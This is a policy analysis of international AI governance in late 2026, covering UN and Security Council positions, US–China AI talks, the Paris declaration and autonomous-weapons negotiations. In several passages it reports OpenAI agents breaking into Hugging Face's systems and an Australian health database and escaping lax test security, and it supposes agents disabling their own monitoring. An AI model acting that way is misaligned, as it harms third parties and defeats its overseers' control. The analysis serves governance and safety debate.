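In his farewell speech to the Assembly, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. This was a step towards limits, since in Geneva in July he had asked for common baselines and ways to evaluate risk, but not for slower development. It was not specifically a step towards a conditional treaty, which would let companies go as fast as they liked until a trigger was met, whereas pacing applies to everyone all the time. A Secretary-General could ask governments to do both, by pacing development now and agreeing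 on when to stop it altogether.

President Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the Assembly. Kratsios had been stating this position for the administration for a year, but the president's saying it himself makes it harder for any official to explore an exception quietly. The American grade remains "rejected". At about the same time, though, the United States was concluding a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents, which suggests that it objects more to international bodies than to commitments between governments.

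### The Security Council on 23 September

France used its presidency of the Council that month to call a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

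Many of the speakers supported standards, or agreed ways to test models, measure their abilities and report accidents. Far fewer supported binding limits on what companies or governments may do. A conditional treaty needs standards to determine whether a trigger has been met and binding limits that take effect when it has. The table shows the positions on each that were reported from the meeting.

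| Speaker | Standards, testing and reporting | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| France | Common rules within the UN, stronger oversight, a global mechanism for governance | Abilities should not grow faster than people can understand and control the risks; no specific rule reported |
| United States | None reported | Opposed; rapid progress is not a reason to pause |
| China | Shared global governance, with equal weight for development and security | None reported |
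| Russia | Human control of AI, which each state would define for itself | No international limit reported; talks must work by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Transparent companies and better protection against AI accidents | Regulation needed to secure AI's benefits; no international limit reported |
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them | Licences for frontier AI |
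| Sam Altman | Common measures of ability and risk, rapid incident reports | Companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe |
| Dario Amodei | Common tests, verification and notice of serious incidents | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |

According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the development of AI's abilities had to keep in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Governments that took this literally would have to slow development whenever safety research fell behind. The principle is a good one for a treaty but very hard to apply, because nobody has a common scale for abilities and safeguards. Barrot asked governments to write rules together under the UN but did not propose such a scale.

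The same report paraphrases Kratsios as saying that the rapid development of frontier AI could not be a reason to press the pause button. In 2023, China's ambassador had wanted people to be able to press one. Kratsios's objection applies especially to a trigger based on automated AI research, because the usual argument for that trigger is that progress would become too fast to manage. Read literally, the objection would not cover a treaty triggered by what a model had done, such as breaking into another company's systems.

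Kratsios also said that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He was willing to have a dialogue, and a body that only convened states might just about qualify as one. A body that also set standards and enabled verification, as the leaders had proposed two days earlier, would be the kind of drift he objected to.

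China disagreed with the United States about who should govern AI, but the published summaries don't show its ambassador, Fu Cong, proposing a limit either. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance. Fu asked for solidarity and for AI that benefits humanity. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted governments to keep control of AI, with each country choosing its own controls. The deputy ambassador also insisted that international talks be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments.

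Britain's foreign secretary said that people would get AI's enormous benefits only once regulation was in place. This was a change of emphasis from a year earlier, when David Lammy told the Council that resilience was the only way forward, but it was not a promise to stop a dangerous training run.

### What Bengio and the company heads asked for

Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design and for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The UN Panel he co-chairs may not prescribe policy, so the licensing proposal must have been his own.

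Licensing comes closer to what a conditional treaty would do than anything else reported from the meeting. A company would need permission before it went ahead, and an authority could refuse if the evidence of safety was too weak. The company would also bear the burden of proof, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves unclear. Countries could start licensing on their own, and a treaty could later commit them all to refuse a licence under the same conditions. But a country with strict licensing may lose its AI companies to a country without it, unless the treaty comes fairly soon.

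Altman's standard is nearly as demanding. He said companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that they could align, monitor and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If this were law, it would stop any training run whose developer could not produce the evidence. But he offered it as a principle for companies. OpenAI's agents had attacked another speaker's company in July, so ministers had grounds to ask who should check that companies met it. Altman accepted part of that point, saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

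Amodei told the Council that AI could be a risk to "humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. His requests were narrower in scope than his essay. He asked for limited agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and for common tests with a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. None of these measures would slow AI development. The ban would add little to existing law, since the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing such weapons by any method. Any later agreement to slow down or stop would depend on the verification systems, so they would add much more.

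Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark told the Security Council in July 2023 that there were no agreed standards for testing frontier systems. Three years later, Amodei and Altman were still asking governments to create them. Companies can reasonably say that this work is slow, but it is also the part of regulation that burdens them least. Ministers who want limits may eventually have to set them using imperfect tests.

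Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed with much of the meeting's tone and warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI to spread control. More open-source AI would make a pause harder to enforce, as China's open models would. But he also suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did. Investigators would need those records to decide whether an incident had met a treaty's trigger.

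### Is waiting for a threshold too slow?

Some campaigners found the week encouraging but insufficient. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

Supporters of an immediate ban have a more basic objection. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues start from the argument that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and ask how governments should respond even if the chance were only 10%. They propose postponing superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, potentially for decades. From this point of view, the leaders' call delays action until states have created the institution, a model has crossed a threshold, and states have then met and agreed on something.

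The UN's record supports the leaders on timing. Governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, and it published its preliminary report a little over 21 months later, in July 2026. If the new institution took as long, its first work would appear in the summer of 2028. The 6 to 12 months that Amodei gave for agents that could take over the internet would have ended in September 2027. An institution that verified anything could take longer than the Panel, which only had to write a report, because it would need access to companies and data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency came into being more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

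This criticism is strong against the leaders' call but weaker against the conditional approach. The main advantage of a conditional treaty is that it saves time, because states negotiate their duties before the trigger occurs. The leaders' call loses that advantage by leaving the duties until afterwards. The threshold could also be close. If states chose "agents under test gain access to an outside company's systems" as the trigger, the summer's events would already have met it, and the treaty would begin much as a ban does. The two camps would then disagree mostly about how much evidence should be needed to start and stop a pause.

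An immediate ban would also take time to arrange, because states would have to negotiate it and would need the same inspections and chip records to enforce it. In September 2026 it also had very little support from the people who would have to carry it out. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause in the United States, but none of the leaders who signed the call asked for one, Amodei later called a pause infeasible, and Kratsios spoke against it in the Council. A government that will not stop now may still be willing to say what would make it stop, and it loses little by preparing. IFP recommends preparations that both a ban and a conditional treaty would need. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, and it wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical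 capacity for verification together.

The case for waiting is weakest when the danger is automated AI research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that full automation could eventually make AI progress ten times faster. At that speed, AI would advance as much during a six-month negotiation as it previously had in five years. If an institution convened states only after AI had reached that point, the models under discussion would be obsolete before the first draft was ready. For this threshold, at least, states would therefore have to agree on the pause before anyone crossed it.

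## September to December 2026: the US–China talks, the Paris declaration and the weapons treaty deadline

Xi Jinping arrived outside Washington for a three-day state visit on 23 September 2026, while the Security Council was discussing frontier AI in New York. A conditional treaty needs both the United States and China, so the few lines on AI that the two governments agreed on that week may matter more to it than the speeches at the UN.

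### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

On 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

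Each government then published its own list of results. AI is the seventh of eight items on China's list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes these agreements in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

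The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and announced that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The American name is also confusing because the dialogue is not limited to what researchers call superintelligence. The governments can use different names in a press release, but a treaty that depends on a trigger would require them to define the same thing in the same way.

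The matching sentences in the two lists show that both governments accepted the same arrangement. The lists are not a treaty, however, so either government could let the dialogue lapse without breaking international law. There is no similar evidence of agreement on most of what the two leaders later discussed in Shenzhen.

### How close an incident channel comes to a trigger

In a conditional treaty, a trigger such as an escape from a test environment would oblige states to pause development. The same event might lead an official in one capital to contact an official in the other through the new incident channel.

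Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, had no known Chinese victim, so American officials could reasonably treat a repeat as a domestic matter, while Chinese officials could just as reasonably want to know at once, because agents loose on the internet can cross borders. The published sentences would support either view. The arrangement also would not have helped Australia, whose health statistics database an OpenAI agent entered, because Australia is not part of it.

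Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. At first the hotline only gave the leaders a way to communicate. In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The AI channel still only provides a way to communicate. Adding a similar duty would take a list of incidents and a deadline for reporting them, but wouldn't require anyone to stop training a model.

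A channel also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries have now agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as speeding up existing work. The AI channel has a difficulty that a military hotline doesn't, because a government usually knows where its own missiles are but may learn what a company's AI agents have done only if the company tells it.

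The arrangement has the rough beginnings of a trigger, but it has no judge, no duty to stop anything and no verification, so it barely earns the grade "borrowed in part". It also does not mention automated AI research, which an incident channel would monitor poorly. A laboratory whose models are rapidly designing better models may have no accident to report, because everything is working as intended.

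Still, MIRI had suggested secure channels between American and Chinese officials as one of the first steps. The channel also fits the Trump administration's stated preference for dealing with real-world harms over forecasts. If the two governments used it a few times and began to agree on which incidents were serious, they would have partly defined a trigger for a conditional treaty, though they probably wouldn't describe it that way.

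### Shenzhen: guardrails without a text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting. Afterwards American officials described agreements on AI that went well beyond September's, but they did so only in spoken remarks. The table shows which agreements were put in writing and which were only spoken.

| Point | Whose statement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments, September | Written, in nearly the same words |
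| AI must always remain under human control | Xi, November | Written in China's account, as Xi's own view |
| More cooperation on "super intelligence" | Trump, November | Written, but only in China's Chinese-language account |
| Shared guardrails for AI | Trump, November | Spoken |
| Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November | Spoken, in a television interview |

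Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the term "minimum guardrails", also without defining it. Either term could cover anything from a shared test for dangerous models to a promise not to let AI launch missiles.

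In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not record a reply. Xinhua's Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Neither account mentions guardrails, the incident channel or the dialogue meeting due that month. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, which could cover AI.

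Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reported that he ranked this among the trip's main achievements. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Human involvement could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone switches the system on.

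Bessent's account may be accurate despite China's silence, since Xinhua's reports are short and also leave out the tariff figures that BigGo Finance reported. But a member of Trump's cabinet has every reason to make the trip sound productive, and the two governments have put a similar promise in writing before. In November 2024, the official American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden both said that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. So far, only the American side has reported the Shenzhen guardrails.

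On the same day, Trump told the leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasted him with Xi. Trump's two positions are consistent if he objects to international bodies but accepts deals with Xi. That leaves an opening for a treaty between two states, each with its own testers, which is close to Barten's original idea. The American grade remains "rejected" because Trump repeated the general refusal and has offered no terms for an exception.

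The United States tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, BigGo Finance reported. This is likely to deepen China's suspicion of a treaty that depends on tracking those same chips.

A written version could come fairly soon. In September Trump and Xi each said they intended to attend the summit the other was hosting, and the United States hosts the G20, the group of large economies, in December. The incident channel appeared in the published lists about a week after Bessent's talks with Chinese officials.

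### The White House Accord as a domestic alternative

The Trump administration has also been building a domestic alternative to international duties. On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the new name for AI without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

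The follow-up came on 3 December, when Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they should check against are settled.

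The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes three layers of supervision: private auditors, a public institute above them, and a government that can order a halt. The reported terms of the Accord include only the private auditors. If an auditor found that a model could disable its own monitoring, the auditor would tell the company paying for the audit, and the company would decide what to do.

Companies can put an arrangement like this into effect much faster than states can ratify a treaty, and this one covers more of the American industry than most voluntary schemes do. A good audit might well catch the kind of lax security that let OpenAI's agents out. But Meta and Nvidia agreed to the terms even though their chief executives oppose limits, so the terms are unlikely to slow anyone down much.

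The Accord's main weakness as a substitute for a treaty is that it contains no commitments to China, which could not rely on pledges that American companies are free to abandon. The audits would be useful to a later treaty if the two countries agreed to exchange the results, but the administration has not proposed this.

### What became of the leaders' call in Paris

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered governments, AI companies and researchers in Paris, where they signed a declaration on AI safety and security. The declaration cites the leaders' September call among the efforts it builds on, so it offers an early test of whether later texts would keep the request for an institution that convenes states when AI systems reach capability thresholds.

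The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed the leaders' call when it was published, so its ideas have now reached some powerful governments. Neither Paris list includes the United States, China or most of the countries whose leaders had signed the call.

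OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face signed alongside the governments, but Google, Meta, SpaceX and all Chinese companies did not. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Canadian list also has four civil society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation.

The table compares the two texts on the points that matter to a conditional treaty.

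| Subject | Leaders' call, September | Paris declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | None |
| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Verification | The institution would make it possible | An area that needs quick results, with no commitment attached |
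| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common framework for testing; developers support outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | States share reports of serious ones | Governments and companies align their categories and share warning signs as well |
| Stopping a model | Nothing | Developers build ways to shut a model down, including during training |

The declaration omits the thresholds and the idea of convening states. In place of the institution, it only raises the question of whether some mechanism would be useful. The word "verification" appears once in both the Dutch and Élysée versions, but not in the corresponding sentence of the Canadian version, which went online about an hour before the French one. Someone may have asked for the word at the last minute, or Ottawa may have posted an old draft.

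The companies' presence probably explains some of this. Heads of government wrote the leaders' call as a request to others, whereas in Paris the companies signed promises about their own models. The Paris text is full of qualifications such as "proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories do "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are whatever standards the national authorities have set or recognised, so a company in a country with weak standards has only promised to comply with those.

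The Paris declaration went further in one respect than the leaders' September call, which had asked only for tests before deployment. Developers committed to build fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model "during training and internal use". This wording covers the stage at which a laboratory would use an unreleased model to automate its own research. The declaration does not mention such research, though it does name loss of control and the risks of growing autonomy.

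Some of the leading companies have thus promised to install something like the pause button that China's ambassador wanted in 2023, but nobody has agreed on who would use it or when. If OpenAI's testers found an agent trying to get out of its test environment, the declaration would require OpenAI to have a working off switch but let the company decide whether to use it. The declaration covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not apply to a copy that had escaped or an open model that other people had downloaded. The signatories did acknowledge a related danger, that users can remove the safeguards from open models.

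The Paris declaration's section on incidents is the most useful for building a treaty trigger. The signatories want to agree on how to classify serious incidents and to share "material precursor signals of serious harm", meaning signs that something worse may follow. A near miss could then count towards the trigger, as a disaster would. The US–China channel lacks a shared classification of this kind, and governments could adopt one agreed under the declaration even if they disliked the rest of the text. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would help testers in one country check results from another.

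The declaration is rated "borrowed in part" because it includes a means of stopping a model but no threshold or finding that would require anyone to do so. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the campaign for red lines, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). That criticism is fair, but the signatories could add some enforcement without waiting for Washington. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Losing Japan, Britain, France and Canada, which are all large markets, would hurt an American company. It would not stop the company from training a model at home, though, and Washington might well retaliate.

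The text remained open to new signatures. Britain also plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the chair, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States, China and India all belong to the G20, so Britain would be able to present its proposals to the governments that were missing in Paris, though it would also need the United States to accept them.

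### The weapons treaty that missed its deadline

Since 2023, António Guterres has called for a binding treaty by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Governments have discussed such a treaty for much longer than they have discussed frontier AI, so those talks are the best available test of how well the UN can negotiate treaties on AI.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. The review conference that began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 was their last realistic chance to start negotiations before Guterres's deadline. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally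 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened over the week:

1. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
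2. By Thursday evening the main phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon delegates were looking at a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was.
4. Overnight the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about two on Saturday morning the text still had the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had gone.

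The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The deadline will pass without a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition, as does Løvold, who supports a treaty. All the specific objections he reports from the last night came from Russia. The Russian delegation had blocked the agenda on the first day, and reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold says the United States helped cut down the text earlier, and thinks it got the outcome it wanted. Hours before the final session, Bessent had praised on television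 an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. The US government evidently prefers making that promise verbally to Xi over making it to all countries in a protocol.

The weapons talks are most comparable to frontier AI in their procedure. If states negotiated a conditional treaty by consensus in a large forum, one unwilling government could weaken a duty to pause into a promise of further work. The likely opponents are also the same. Russia told the Security Council in September that international talks on AI must work by consensus, and the Geneva conference shows how much influence that rule gives it.

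The comparison with a weapons ban is weaker on the number of states that have to agree. Dozens of armies can build or buy autonomous weapons, and a ban without Russia would leave out a country at war. Russia has no company at the frontier of AI, so the United States and China could agree on a pause without it. A weapons ban would also restrict armies as soon as it took effect, while a conditional treaty would require little until its trigger occurred. That should make a conditional treaty easier to sign, but there is reason for some caution, because Russia refused even to begin negotiating on weapons, although doing so would not have required it to give up anything at first.

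Verification also differs. An army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with a software update that no inspector would see, whereas a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. The weapons talks are therefore a better guide to the choice of forum than to whether a treaty on frontier AI could work.

Supporters of a weapons treaty can still leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The United States signed but never ratified it. That route might produce a useful treaty on autonomous weapons, because each country that joins changes what its own army does. The same route would be much less useful for frontier AI if the United States stayed out.

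### The Assembly and the next Secretary-General

The leaders addressed their call to the UN's members, and the General Assembly is the natural place for them to act on it. Members could pass a resolution there by majority, without American consent, asking the Secretary-General to set out options for an institution or the Panel to study which capability thresholds scientists can measure. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN's universal processes might eventually bring together the coalitions of like-minded states and the narrow US–China deal. Those processes would have to move faster than the weapons talks to be useful.

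Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, five weeks after giving governments another year to agree on AI safeguards, so his successor will have to press them to meet that deadline. The next Secretary-General will also recommend the Panel's next 40 members when the current terms end in early 2029.

Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace and security. This power suits a conditional treaty because a Secretary-General could announce in advance which findings about a frontier model would lead him or her to use it. The Council would not have to act, but the warning would come from an official whom neither the United States nor China employs.
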